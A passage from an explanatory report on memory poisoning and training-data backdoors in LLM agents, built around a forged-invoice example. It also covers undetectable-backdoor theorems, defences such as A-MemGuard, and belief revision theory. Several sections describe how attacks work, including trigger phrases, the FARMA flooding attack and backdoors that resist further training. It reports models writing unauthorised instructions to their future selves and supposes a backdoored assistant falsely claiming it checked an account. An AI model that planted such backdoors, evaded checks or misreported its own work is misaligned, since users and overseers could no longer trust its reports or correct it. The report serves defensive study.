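| Dummy backdoor | 1.0% | 7.1% | 2.0% |

The dummy method left this model about as helpful as before, although a Mistral model lost around half a point on a ten-point scale. BEEAR weakened the random-string backdoor but reduced helpfulness much more, lowering Llama's score from 5.30 to 1.59.

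The defender needs to know what the backdoor makes the model do, though not what triggers it. A dummy backdoor that made the model insult its user did not reliably remove one that made it comply with harmful requests. The firm would therefore have to guess that its backdoor concerned payments. Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting several dummies with different purposes, which takes more work and could make the model less useful. They did not test the defence against attackers who knew about it.

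*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also cites latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal activity while training it to behave well. In the models tested, this improved removal of the poison without knowledge of its trigger. The paper cautions that neither this training nor the probes guarantee safety in general.

A defender would also struggle to tell whether any of these repairs had worked. Researchers test a repair by trying the trigger they planted, but a firm with an unknown backdoor can't do that. A low rate of bad behaviour on ordinary prompts proves little, because the backdoor didn't activate on those before the repair either. A failed repair can also make a backdoor harder to detect. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that Hubinger and colleagues found this with adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs chosen to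 provoke bad behaviour.

The developer could retrain the model from scratch, but that takes weeks or months of computing, and the backdoor would return unless someone first removed the poison from the data. The corrected model would then have to replace the old one everywhere.

### The undetectability theorem

Better scanners may not solve the problem in general. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company returns a model h̃ and secretly keeps a key. With the key, it can turn any application x into a slightly different x′ that gets the opposite decision. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test D,

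|Pr[D(h̃) = 1] − Pr[D(h) = 1]| is negligible

where h is an honestly trained model and D outputs 1 when it judges a model to be backdoored. In other words, the test flags backdoored models no more often than clean ones, apart from a vanishingly small difference.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves two main results, one of which concerns tests that can only submit inputs and observe the decisions. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse), a trainer can take a model produced by any training procedure and add a backdoor that these tests cannot detect. The trainer attaches a digital signature check to the model, and a valid signature in the input overrides the normal decision. Nobody without the secret key can produce a valid signature, so no feasible amount of testing will find an input that reveals the backdoor.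 Someone who examines the weights might still notice the signature check.

The other result covers tests that can see all the weights and training data, but only for certain simple models. One of them computes

h(x) = sign Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

An honest trainer draws the numbers gᵢ at random and learns only the weights wᵢ. A dishonest one draws each gᵢ so that its product with the secret key k is almost exactly a half, ignoring whole numbers. Adding k to the input then moves every cosine by half a turn. Since

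cos(2π(z + ½)) = −cos(2πz)

every term changes sign, and so does the decision. The rigged numbers look random to any efficient test, provided that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are as hard as cryptographers believe.

In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built this second kind with ordinary scientific software. Their statistical tests found no difference between clean and backdoored models. The tests show that the construction is practical, but the guarantee that untried tests would also find no difference still depends on the cryptographic assumption.

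Further training may not help either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a trainer can convert any neural network into a slightly larger one that gives the same outputs but has a gradient of zero for every loss, so training steps leave its weights unchanged. This protects the signature-based backdoor, but they left open whether the lattice-based one can survive further training.

These results apply to a dishonest trainer who controls the model's construction or the random numbers used in training. The attacker in the invoice case only plants text and leaves the training to an honest developer. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that backdoors made by poisoning data would probably be detectable, because existing statistical defences can find traces of them. The theorem therefore doesn't establish whether a scanner would find or miss such a backdoor.

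The models in the proof also differ greatly from modern language models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the result about visible weights covers networks with a single layer of weights drawn from a known random distribution, whereas nobody has a formula for the distribution of a pretrained model's weights. The lattice-based trigger also adds small amounts to numerical inputs, which has no direct equivalent in a written invoice. Later work extends the result to language models, but according to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), this work relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a technique for hiding how a program works. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* describes that technique as still impractical.

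The theorem matters most to a firm that takes a model from a trainer it doesn't trust, because a clean inspection could never rule out a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce the risk without detecting the backdoor. The client could demand proof that the trainer followed the agreed procedure and used properly generated random numbers, or it could add noise to each input and average the model's outputs, which defeats triggers smaller than the noise. Neither helps much against planted text, since an honest developer would pass the first check and the second method is designed for numerical inputs.

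### The two attacks compared

The time between the attack and the harm affects what an investigator can still find. The forged letter arrives about a month before the money leaves, so the email is probably still in the inbox. Poisoned pretraining text may predate the harm by much longer, and the original web page may no longer exist.

| | Memory poisoning | Training data poisoning |
|---|---|---|
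| Attacker access | Text that the agent reads, such as an email | Text that a developer trains on; Hu and colleagues' attacker supplied at most 0.1% of it and had no other access |
| Agents affected | Usually one, or everyone who shares its memory | Every agent that runs on the weights |
| Delay | Until a related request; in one memory system, the planted instruction still worked more than 30 sessions later | Until training ends and the trigger appears; pretraining alone takes weeks or months |
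| Visibility | Readable, but a consistency check still let 22.5% of split attacks and 27.8% of dormant ones succeed | No readable entry, and near-normal scores on clean tests; a scanner found 36 of 41 fixed-output backdoors |
| Method of repair | Delete or correct entries; agents removed the poison in 86.3% of cases, and in 56.1% did so without losing good memories | Further training, which cut success to 1–7% in one Llama model when the defender knew the backdoor's purpose; otherwise retraining on cleaned data |
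| Evidence that a repair worked | Compare the memory before and after, then repeat the request; removing known poison corrected 89–96% of corrupted responses | Try the trigger, if anyone knows it; a clean scan lowers suspicion only for backdoors the scanner can detect |

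## What each kind of poisoning does to trust in the agent

Suppose the firm's owner notices account B on the July payment and asks the assistant whether it is sure. If the assistant's memory is poisoned but its weights are sound, asking may help. The model can compare the memory entry with what the user said in March and suggest calling the supplier, because the false claim is only an input to its reasoning, which still works.

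If a backdoor led the assistant to choose account B, the owner's question goes to the same weights that produced that choice. The invoice with its trigger phrase is probably still in the context, so the backdoor can affect the answer as well as the payment. The assistant might report that it checked the account and found nothing wrong, and asking it to check again would not help. Any assurance has to come from outside the model, such as from a person, a different model or ordinary software.

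This fits Slocum and colleagues' finding that a model gives up false claims in its prompt more readily than trained-in ones.

The contrast also affects what a test can establish. Let e be the chance that a false account number reaches the assistant, and m the chance that the assistant's own check misses it. Then

P(wrong payment) = e × m

If e is 0.05 and the assistant catches nine false numbers in ten, m is 0.1 and the result is 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. A developer can estimate m by planting false entries and counting how many the assistant catches. But for a backdoored model, that estimate holds only when the trigger is absent. When the trigger is present, m could be close to 1, even if the model did well in the test.

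A backdoor should also cause wider distrust than a false memory entry. If the firm finds a false entry, it has reason to doubt other claims from the same email and anything the assistant derived from them. A backdoor gives it reason to doubt the assistant's work on any task where the trigger might appear, and every other firm whose assistant runs on those weights has the same reason for doubt.

In practice, the distinction is less clear. Models trained on clean data often act on stored claims without checking them, and a backdoored model may judge well when its trigger is absent.

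### How readily sound models doubt a memory

In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) tested four sizes of the open model Qwen3, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They built 300 scenarios, such as booking a meeting room, and gave the models memories containing outdated values. Nobody had planted these values, but a model faces much the same decision when an attacker plants false ones.

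In the half of the scenarios where the prompt contained no other source, the models acted on the stale value 92% to 100% of the time. Following the memory was a reasonable guess in those scenarios, because the models had to choose one of three answers without other evidence.

The other scenarios are more informative because the prompt also gave the current value, attributed to an authoritative tool such as a calendar. The table shows how often each model followed the stale note anyway. At higher levels, the note was more plausible, for example because it looked more recent.

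| Model size | Plain note | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 19% | 48% | 43% | 63% |
| 1.7 billion | 0% | 43% | 45% | 72% |
| 4 billion | 0% | 9% | 83% | 93% |
| 8 billion | 0% | 2% | 94% | 100% |

The largest model never followed a plain stale note but always followed the most plausible one. Hu and Ramachandran then varied four features of the note separately. Dating it later than the tool's value raised reliance on it by 56 percentage points in the largest model and 26 in the smallest, and a difference of one day was enough. An official-sounding source added only 11 to 14 points at any model size. The larger models could read the dates correctly, so they seem to have interpreted them correctly but given them too much weight.

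Preferring newer information gives the forger an advantage, without the forger having to fake a date. The user gave account A in March and the forged letter gave account B in June, so B really is the newer claim. The preference is often right, but a claim's date doesn't show who made it.

The same experiment shows how much a sound model can improve with better inputs and no change to its weights. When Hu and Ramachandran added a source and date to each item, the largest model's accuracy rose from 41% to 95%, and the smallest model's from 49% to 79%. Removing the stale note brought every model to at least 95%. A written rule to prefer the newest authoritative source had little effect.

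These models are much smaller than those in most commercial products, so the exact percentages may not carry over. Newer models also differ widely from each other. In Motwani's test, three models refused to act on untrusted entries, but Llama 4 Maverick acted on them in 347 of 349 cases.

A model can retrieve the right information and still not use it. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) attributes many memory failures to the step after retrieval, when the model decides how to use an entry. An outdated preference could still influence an answer even when the model had recognised the newer one. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) cites a benchmark of invalidated memories on which the best model reached 55.2% accuracy, even after retrieving the updated evidence. It also cites agents that took an irreversible action and only then recognised that they should have declined.

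### Checking a source or asking the user

A model that doubts an entry still has to decide what to do about it. In *Remember, Verify, or Ask?*, Li, Yao and Zheng (2026) gave four models a claim from an earlier conversation and a new situation where it might matter. The model could store the claim permanently, use it only for the current task, verify it against an outside source, or ask the user. For example, it should check a restaurant's opening hours against an outside source, but ask the user what "make it like last time" means if that could refer to several earlier documents.

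The test had 70 items, of which 18 required an outside check and 12 required a question to the user. The model named its choice in one version and selected a tool that would carry it out in the other.

| Model | Accuracy, naming | Checks recognised | Questions recognised | Accuracy, tools | Checks recognised | Questions recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 94.4% | 50.0% | 51.4% | 77.8% | 58.3% |
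| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.4% | 88.9% | 50.0% | 52.9% | 55.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.7% | 66.7% | 0% | 34.3% | 5.6% | 8.3% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 62.9% | 72.2% | 41.7% | 15.7% | 5.6% | 0% |

When naming their choice, all four models were better at recognising when to check a source than when to ask the user. But the samples are small. Li and colleagues compared the two rates under 12 combinations of model and prompt, and only three differences, none involving a Claude model, remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

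The drop in accuracy with tools matters more for trust in an agent. Gemma chose to write to memory 41 times out of 70, checked a source once and never asked the user. Li and colleagues also worded the tool prompt differently, so the tools may not explain the whole drop. Even so, a firm that asks a model how it would handle a doubtful claim may learn little about what the model will do when it has the tools.

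Better instructions also helped, with a short written policy raising Haiku's accuracy at naming the right choice from 62.9% to 85.7%. An agent with sound weights is therefore capable of doubt, and its developer can strengthen that capacity through labels and instructions, but the agent still might not use it.

### What a backdoored model can still judge

An agent with backdoored weights can still make useful judgements. The agents that Hu, Hu and colleagues poisoned behaved almost normally when the trigger was absent, and nothing suggests that such a model would then be worse at checking account numbers.

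The firm could use this by checking payments without showing the model the invoice. Each evening, a new session would receive only the supplier's name, the account on file and the account paid. Because the trigger phrase is in the invoice text, the new session would never see it and could notice that the two accounts differ, even if it ran on the same weights as the session that sent the payment.

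This works only if the review leaves out the trigger, but the firm doesn't know what the trigger is. It might be the supplier's name. In *SilentCall* the trigger was a date in the system prompt, which a review session would probably also contain. A false belief trained into the model without a trigger is worse, since it could affect every session. A simple program that compares the two account numbers would avoid these problems, although it could not check whether A was still the right account.

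A model with flawed weights can also write bad records without help from an outsider. *OpenAI's models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a case that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. During reinforcement learning, some models put unauthorised instructions into the summaries that let them continue a long task after a context reset. OpenAI found 27 summaries containing such instructions in one training run of an unreleased model, and at least one of the instructions changed later behaviour.

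Deleting those summaries would not have repaired the models, which could have written more. But because the summaries were readable, they exposed a fault that would have been hard to find by inspecting the weights. If the firm's assistant keeps producing false entries that no email or user message explains, the firm should suspect the model as well as the memory.

### When a second opinion is independent

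A firm might try to protect itself by asking several agents and following the majority. Suppose three agents each choose between accounts A and B. Each has a separate memory that contains the false claim with probability 0.05. An agent with a poisoned memory chooses B, and the others choose A. The majority is wrong if two or three memories are poisoned:

P(majority wrong) = 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725

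This is about one seventh of the risk with a single agent. With five agents it falls to about 0.0012.

Now suppose all three agents run on the same weights, which carry a backdoor with probability 0.05, and all three read the invoice with the trigger. If the trigger always activates the backdoor, the agents are either all right or all wrong. The probability of a wrong majority is therefore 0.05, and adding a hundred more copies would not change it.

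Extra copies can even make matters worse. If the backdoor is present and fires with probability f in each copy, independently of the others, then

P(majority wrong) = 3f² − 2f³

A majority vote among three copies of an agent reduces errors only if each copy's probability of error, f, is below one half. The vote is wrong with probability 0.104 when f is 0.2, but with probability 0.896 when f is 0.8, which is worse than using a single agent. These figures assume that the copies fail independently, which may not be true when they read the same invoice, since some requests trigger a backdoor more reliably than others.

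A shared memory store has the same effect as shared weights. If the three agents all retrieve the June note, they are repeating one source, and the risk returns to 0.05. Separate stores don't help either if the forger sends the same letter to all three inboxes. Let s be the probability of some common cause that misleads every agent at once. Then

P(majority wrong) = s + (1 − s) × 0.00725

With a 1% chance of a common cause (s = 0.01), the result is about 0.017, and the common cause contributes more to the risk than all the separate failures together. Once the firm has a few agents, it would gain more by making them less alike than by adding another.

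Using different models helps, but they may still have a lot in common. Shahriar and colleagues found that nearly all the agent security research they surveyed used GPT models. Different developers may also train on the same public web pages or distil from the same teacher model, so one attacker's text could reach several models. It is uncertain whether the same backdoor would form in each of them, because results varied widely between training runs of a single model.

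### Looking for consensus within one memory

The same idea can work inside a single agent, by comparing its memories with one another. In 2025 Wei, Yang and colleagues proposed such a defence, A-MemGuard. As *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) describes it, the agent retrieves a set of memories and reasons from each one separately. A-MemGuard scores how far each line of reasoning departs from the others and filters out memories whose reasoning deviates from the consensus. It also saves the rejected reasoning as "lessons" in a separate memory, which the agent consults when it revises later actions.

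This can catch an attack that a filter on wording would miss. The entry "The supplier's account is B" looks harmless, but it would send the payment to B when four other entries would send it to A. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that A-MemGuard stops over 95% of attacks and reduces processing speed by about 15%.

The defence depends on false entries being a minority. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) reports that A-MemGuard works against attacks that inject few entries but fails against FARMA, an attack that floods the memory with consistent forgeries until they become the consensus. In the invoice case, the assistant could create this problem by itself, because once it recorded a payment to B, the entries for B would outnumber those for A.

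A consensus check can't work when the memory holds only one relevant entry, because there is nothing to compare that entry with. *MemForm* (2026), which adapted A-MemGuard for its own benchmark, skipped the check in such cases instead of declaring the entry safe. A strict consensus rule would probably also reject a supplier's genuine notice of a new account, because the notice would disagree with every earlier entry.

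A-MemGuard is therefore best suited to a few false entries among many independent, correct ones. It offers little protection against a backdoor, because the same weights produce every line of reasoning. A trigger in the user's request can affect all of them, and their agreement would then make the wrong payment look safer.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

Developers have begun to publish rules for how their models should treat claims they cannot verify. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its model to behave and is used in training it. It covers text in a user's message that purports to come from Anthropic or from the operator, the business that deploys Claude. Without verification, Claude should be wary of trusting such text more than it trusts the user. It can be less wary if the text asks for more caution.

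The passage is about messages, but its reasoning could extend to stored entries. An unverified note telling the assistant to confirm every payment is less dangerous than one telling it to stop. The first note can still do harm, though. Motwani cites work in which planted warnings made agents withhold legitimate actions.

Claude's constitution, written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith, also warns that because training is "still far from perfect", a particular version of Claude could have harmful values or mistaken views without anyone having intended it. Humans therefore need to be able to find and correct such faults, and the constitution asks Claude not to undermine this oversight even when it is confident in its own reasoning. The passage covers training faults in general rather than backdoors in particular, but the same problem arises with backdoors. A model with a damaged sense of what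 is right may be as confident as a sound one, so its confidence doesn't show whether it needs correcting.

OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, stresses good judgement in situations that instructions do not cover, and faithfulness to human intent and oversight. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI explains that each instruction has an authority level, which helps the model decide which to follow when OpenAI, a developer and a user disagree. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, an earlier version of this ranking placed untrusted data below all three, and the model ignored it by default.

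The October revision added a subsection called "consider context carefully". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes it as guidance on how the model should use conversations, memories and other evidence to understand what people intend and prefer. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) adds that the new version tells models to remain correctable, make errors and risks visible, and not evade monitoring or shutdown.

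Rules about authority solve only part of the memory problem. They can stop the assistant from obeying a command hidden in an email, but the forged letter contains a statement, and the assistant has to decide whether to believe it. A supplier's account number also isn't one of the user's intentions or preferences.

Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not match the constitution, and KIberblick quotes OpenAI's warning that production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Outsiders can still test a model against these documents, although a good result would not rule out a backdoor.

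### What each party could ask for

The firm's owner can ask to see the memory entries behind a payment, with the date and original source of each. If the source of account B is an email, the owner can call the supplier on a number the firm already had. The call settles whether account B is the supplier's, even if the assistant handled the email badly. The owner has no such way to check the weights, and the assistant's own assurance adds little. The owner would learn more by asking the maker which model the assistant runs on, who examined that model, and for what kinds of backdoor. The owner could also ask for a control that works even if the model fails, such as software that blocks payments to accounts the user has not confirmed.

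A developer who builds the assistant on another company's model can ask for more evidence. To assess the memory, the developer needs tests that follow planted claims from the first document to a later payment, preferably in a memory that has already been in use for months. Logs should cover many sessions. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* points out that the planting looks like a normal write and the exploitation like a normal read, so no single session contains evidence of both.

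To assess the weights, the developer can ask the company where the training data came from, which teacher models it used, and whether the test results are for the exact version on offer. If the company does not release its weights, the developer cannot scan them but could ask for a report from an outside evaluator who has. Examining one copy of the weights covers every identical copy, whereas each assistant's memory needs its own audit.

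Suppose the assistant tells another company's agent that the supplier's account is now B. The receiving agent should ask for the original letter and a source record attached by software, because the assistant could be accurately repeating a false memory. The assistant's statement that it has checked the change is weak evidence under either kind of poisoning. The receiving agent also needs to learn from the operator which weights the assistant runs on, through a channel the assistant cannot write to. If both agents run on the same weights, their agreement adds little evidence. The receiving agent could then ask a person or a different model, leaving out the invoice text in case it contains the trigger.

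## Belief revision theory and whether to accept a new claim

When the forged letter arrives in June, the assistant's memory lists the supplier's account as A, but the letter lists it as B. The assistant could replace A with B, keep both or ignore the letter. Philosophers and computer scientists have studied such choices since the 1980s and call the subject belief revision. Most of their work builds on a 1985 paper by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, whose initials gave the theory its name, AGM. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), the theory came partly from attempts to formalise changes in legal codes, where new rules can also conflict with old ones.

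### Belief sets and three ways to change them

AGM represents an agent's beliefs as a belief set, which is a set of sentences K that contains everything that logically follows from it. In notation, K = Cn(K), where Cn(K) is the set of all logical consequences of K. Suppose the assistant believes that the supplier's account is A and that the supplier has only one account. Its belief set then also contains "B is not the supplier's account", even if the assistant never wrote that down.

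An agent can change a belief set in three ways:

- Expansion adds a claim p with its consequences and removes nothing: K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}).
- Contraction, written K ÷ p, removes p and enough other beliefs that the rest no longer imply p. It adds nothing.
- Revision, written K * p, adds p and removes enough old beliefs to keep the result consistent.

Expansion would be disastrous here. Adding account B to the beliefs above produces a contradiction, and in classical logic every sentence follows from a contradiction, so the assistant would believe that every account in the world was the supplier's. Revision avoids this by making room for the new claim first. The Levi identity, which takes its name from the philosopher Isaac Levi, defines revision in two steps:

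K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

where ¬p means "not p". The assistant first stops believing that B is not the supplier's account, and then adds that it is.

The theory does not pick out a single correct revision. Instead, it sets six basic postulates that any rational revision should satisfy.

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K * p = Cn(K * p) | The result is again a belief set |
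| Success | p ∈ K * p | The agent believes the new claim |
| Inclusion | K * p ⊆ K + p | The agent adds only the new claim and what follows from it and the old beliefs |
| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K * p = K + p | If the new claim contradicts nothing, the agent gives up nothing |
| Consistency | If p is consistent, so is K * p | The agent never ends up with a contradiction unless the new claim is itself one |
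| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, then K * p = K * q | The wording of the claim makes no difference |

Two supplementary postulates, Superexpansion and Subexpansion, govern revision by two claims joined with "and".

### Three revisions of the same memory

Suppose the assistant has two relevant beliefs:

- a: A is one of the supplier's accounts.
- u: The supplier does not use both A and B.

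The letter adds the claim b, that B is one of the supplier's accounts. Since a, u and b cannot all be true, accepting b means giving up a, u or both. The assistant could drop a and keep u, which leaves B as the right account and A as a closed one. It could drop u and keep a, and conclude that the supplier has two accounts. Or it could drop both, believing b and having no opinion about A. All three results are consistent and satisfy the six postulates.

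Gärdenfors proposed choosing between them by epistemic entrenchment, an ordering of beliefs by how much the agent would lose by giving them up. An agent would normally give up a single fact before a law of nature, for example, because the law explains more. The exact rule is that a belief q survives contraction by p if

p < (p ∨ q)

where < means "is less entrenched than" and ∨ means "or". In this example, the rule comes down to comparing u with another of the assistant's beliefs, v: "If B is one of the supplier's accounts, A still is too." (The assistant believes v because it believes a.) If u is more entrenched, the assistant switches from A to B. If v is more entrenched, it keeps both accounts. If they are equally entrenched, it loses both and is left with B alone.

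Without such an ordering, the postulates allow an agent to throw away all its old beliefs whenever a new claim contradicts any of them, an example given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. An assistant that worked this way would forget every supplier after reading one letter that contradicted any of its beliefs. *When is an Example a Counterexample?* (2013) calls the six basic postulates alone "much too permissive". The ordering therefore matters a great deal, but the survey *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) observes that the theory offers limited guidance on where to get one.

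No ordering would protect the firm from the forger, because all three revisions include b. Entrenchment determines which old beliefs the assistant gives up, but does not affect whether it accepts the new one.

### Why Success suits an attacker

Success applies to every p, so anyone who controls an input can choose what the agent comes to believe. They can also choose what it stops believing, because Consistency requires the agent to remove whatever conflicts with the new claim. If the letter reads "We have closed account A and now use only B", every AGM revision removes A, however entrenched it was and whether or not the forger knew it was in the memory.

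The same postulate helps the user correct the assistant. Almeida and Casals point out that a new claim overrides even entrenched beliefs when it arrives, but loses that priority once it has been accepted. The assistant therefore believes the most recent message. If the user restores A, the forger can bring back B with a second letter.

An AGM agent is also never informed about its own epistemic state, as *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision* (Camargo, 2026) notes. After the revision, the assistant believes that the account is B, but its belief set has no record that it believed something else yesterday or that a letter changed its belief.

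Success is the most controversial of the six postulates, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. One defense is to read AGM as a theory of what to do after deciding to accept a claim. *Belief Revision and Trust* (2014) treats AGM revision this way, as an ideal case in which the agent completely trusts the new information. *Dynamics of Beliefs* recommends other methods for cases where the agent need not believe what it hears. On this reading, Success does no harm if something else has already checked the claim.

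### Revision that can refuse a claim

Methods that drop Success go by the name of non-prioritised revision, since they don't automatically put the new claim ahead of the old ones. Makinson's screened revision (1997) protects a set X of core beliefs. The core beliefs that the agent currently holds are X ∩ K, and the rule is:

- If p is consistent with X ∩ K, revise by p without removing anything in X ∩ K.
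- Otherwise, leave K unchanged.

If the firm put a and u in the core, the forged letter would have no effect. A genuine notice would have no effect either until the user took a out of the core. The core also gives no protection on subjects it doesn't cover, such as a new supplier's account.

Credibility-limited revision, which Hansson, Fermé, Cantwell and Falappa published in 2001, uses a set C of credible claims:

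- If p ∈ C, the result is K * p.
- Otherwise, the result is K.

This method can refuse a claim that contradicts nothing the agent believes, so it could handle the case of the new supplier. *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* (Booth and Varzinczak, 2026) describes a version where the agent looks for the best situations in which the new claim is true. The agent ignores the claim if its ordering of situations yields none.

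A set of credible claims is awkward to use for an agent's memory because its members are sentences, and "B is the supplier's account" is the same sentence whether the user or a forger writes it. To treat the two differently, the firm would need a separate set for each source.

The two methods above also leave the assistant only two options, to accept the letter or to ignore it. Garapa, Fermé and Reis (2023), in *System of Spheres-based Two Level Credibility-limited Revisions*, study a method with a third. It uses a set H of highly credible claims and a set L of less credible ones:

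- If p ∈ H, the result is K * p.
- If p ∈ L, the result is (K * p) ∩ K.
- Otherwise, the result is K.

Suppose the firm assigns these levels by source, and the assistant starts with a and u, with u more entrenched than v. If the user reports the change to B, the claim is highly credible and the assistant switches to B. If an unknown sender reports it, the assistant keeps A. A letter from the supplier's usual email address might belong at the middle level. The assistant then keeps only the beliefs it would hold both before and after accepting the claim:

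- Before: A is an account of the supplier's and B is not.
- After: B is an account of the supplier's and A is not.
- In common: exactly one of A and B is an account of the supplier's.

This is the contraction of K by ¬b. The assistant no longer believes that B is wrong, but it doesn't believe that B is right either. It has no basis for paying either account and would have to ask someone, which is sensible when the letter could be genuine or forged.

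But a forger can use the middle level to cast doubt on A and so delay a legitimate payment, as with crude taint tracking. The result also depends on the ordering. If v were more entrenched than u, accepting the letter would give the assistant both accounts, and the belief in common would be that A is one of them, so the assistant would go on paying A.

### Trust before revision

Another approach changes the claim before the agent uses it to revise its beliefs. Booth and Hunter (2018), in *Trust as a Precursor to Belief Revision*, start from the observation that people often trust a source only within its area of expertise. Their earlier paper used a doctor and a jeweller as examples. A patient may trust the doctor to tell one illness from another, but not to tell a diamond from glass.

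They represent this by dividing all possible situations into groups, with a different division for each source. Two situations belong to the same group if the agent does not trust the source to tell them apart. When source s reports p, the agent takes every group that contains at least one situation where p is true and combines them into a weaker claim, Πₛ(p). It then revises by the weaker claim:

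K ∘ p = K * Πₛ(p)

The assistant might trust the supplier's emails on delivery dates but not on whether the account is A or B. It then treats the claim "The account is B" as "The account is A or B", which it already believes, so the claim changes nothing. The assistant can still accept a delivery date from the same email.

This avoids the problem with credible sentences, because each source has its own division. But the assistant needs the name of each report's source to know which division to apply, and agents often lose that name when they summarise a session. The basic version also has no numerical degrees of reliability, so the assistant either trusts the source to make a distinction or doesn't. Booth and Hunter also show that their method is open to manipulation, because a source can sometimes have an incentive to pass on misleading information.

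### A memory as a belief base

A belief set includes everything that follows from its claims. "The account is A" implies "The account is A or it is raining", and any other claim could replace "it is raining", so the set is infinite and no memory could store it. Later theorists therefore developed belief bases, which contain only the claims an agent holds independently of its other beliefs. The agent works out the consequences when it needs them.

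Two belief bases can support the same beliefs and still change differently. In an example adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one assistant has stored "The supplier's account is A" and "July's payment goes to A". Another has stored "The supplier's account is A" and "July's payment goes to the supplier's account". Both believe that July's payment goes to A, and their belief sets are identical. The user then tells both that the supplier has moved to account C. The first assistant still believes that July's payment goes to A, while the second concludes that it goes to C.

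An agent's memory is much closer to a base than to a belief set. It is finite, and the model draws consequences from its entries only when it reads them together. The memory can also hold a contradiction without becoming useless. Every contradictory belief set contains all sentences, so all such sets are identical, but a base that lists both A and B for one supplier still has good entries about the others. Software can also attach a source and date to each entry. Almeida and Casals list the lack of such marking among the criticisms of AGM, which does not distinguish original from derived beliefs once they are in the belief set.

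With a base M, the agent can also store a claim first and resolve the conflict later. In external revision, the agent adds p to M and then contracts by ¬p. In semi-revision, it adds p and then restores consistency by giving up either p or some of the old entries. With semi-revision, the assistant could record the letter's claim beside the user's, compare the two and reject B. This wouldn't work with a belief set, because adding B would erase every distinction between what the assistant believed before and what it didn't.

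An agent's memory resembles a belief base less once the agent has acted on its entries. The theory assumes that each element of a base is held independently of the others, but a record of a payment to B depends on the forged letter.

### Many revisions in a row

An assistant revises its memory every working day, but the AGM postulates cover only one revision at a time. *Belief Revision and Rational Inference* points out that whenever a postulate mentions two revisions, both start from the same belief set K. The postulates therefore don't connect how the assistant revises in July with how it revised in June.

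Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed four further postulates in 1997 to fill this gap:

1. If q implies p, then (K * p) * q = K * q.
2. If q implies ¬p, then (K * p) * q = K * q.
3. If K * q implies p, then (K * p) * q implies p.
4. If K * q does not imply ¬p, then (K * p) * q does not imply ¬p.

The second helps a firm that catches the forgery. If the letter claims that the account is B, and the user then corrects this to A and not B, the assistant ends up with the beliefs it would have had if the letter had never arrived.

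But the guarantee covers only a correction that contradicts the letter's claim. If the user instead says, "That letter was a forgery," B could still be true, since a forged letter could happen to contain the right account number. Whether the assistant returns to A depends on how it accepted B. Almeida and Casals describe several methods, each of which reorders the possible situations by plausibility. Assume that before reading the letter, the assistant considered the least plausible situation to be one where B was right and the letter was forged.

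Conservative revision moves to the top of the ranking only the most plausible situation in which the new claim is true, here the one where B is right and the letter is genuine. When the assistant learns that the letter was forged, it discards that situation and returns to the one it believed before, in which A is right. Moderate revision ranks every situation where B is right above every situation where B is wrong, so the assistant still believes B after learning of the forgery. Both methods satisfy all four of Darwiche and Pearl's postulates. Radical revision permanently excludes every situation where B is wrong, so no later correction could restore A.

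Two assistants can therefore have the same current belief about the account but respond in opposite ways to the same correction, because their orderings differ. A memory that holds only a list of current facts does not record the ordering. An assistant that overwrites A when it accepts B may have no earlier belief to restore if it later rejects B.

### The postulates in a working memory system

Most of this theory has not been implemented. Almeida and Casals start from a 1980 bibliography of about 250 works and compare the programs of that period, some of which recorded the reasons for each belief, with the theory that followed. They argue that the theory of belief bases is now mature enough to build into real agents, but their survey only lays the groundwork for an implementation. Exact AGM revision is also generally co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in the worst case.

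*Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents* (Park, 2026) does provide one, in a system called Kumiho. Each subject in its memory, such as the supplier's account, has a series of numbered versions that nobody can alter. A movable tag marks the current one. To revise, the system creates a new version, links it to the one it supersedes and moves the tag. The agent's belief base is whatever the tags point to. If the assistant accepted the letter, version 2 would list account B, and version 1, which lists account A, would disappear from ordinary searches but remain in the history. The user could restore it by moving the tag back.

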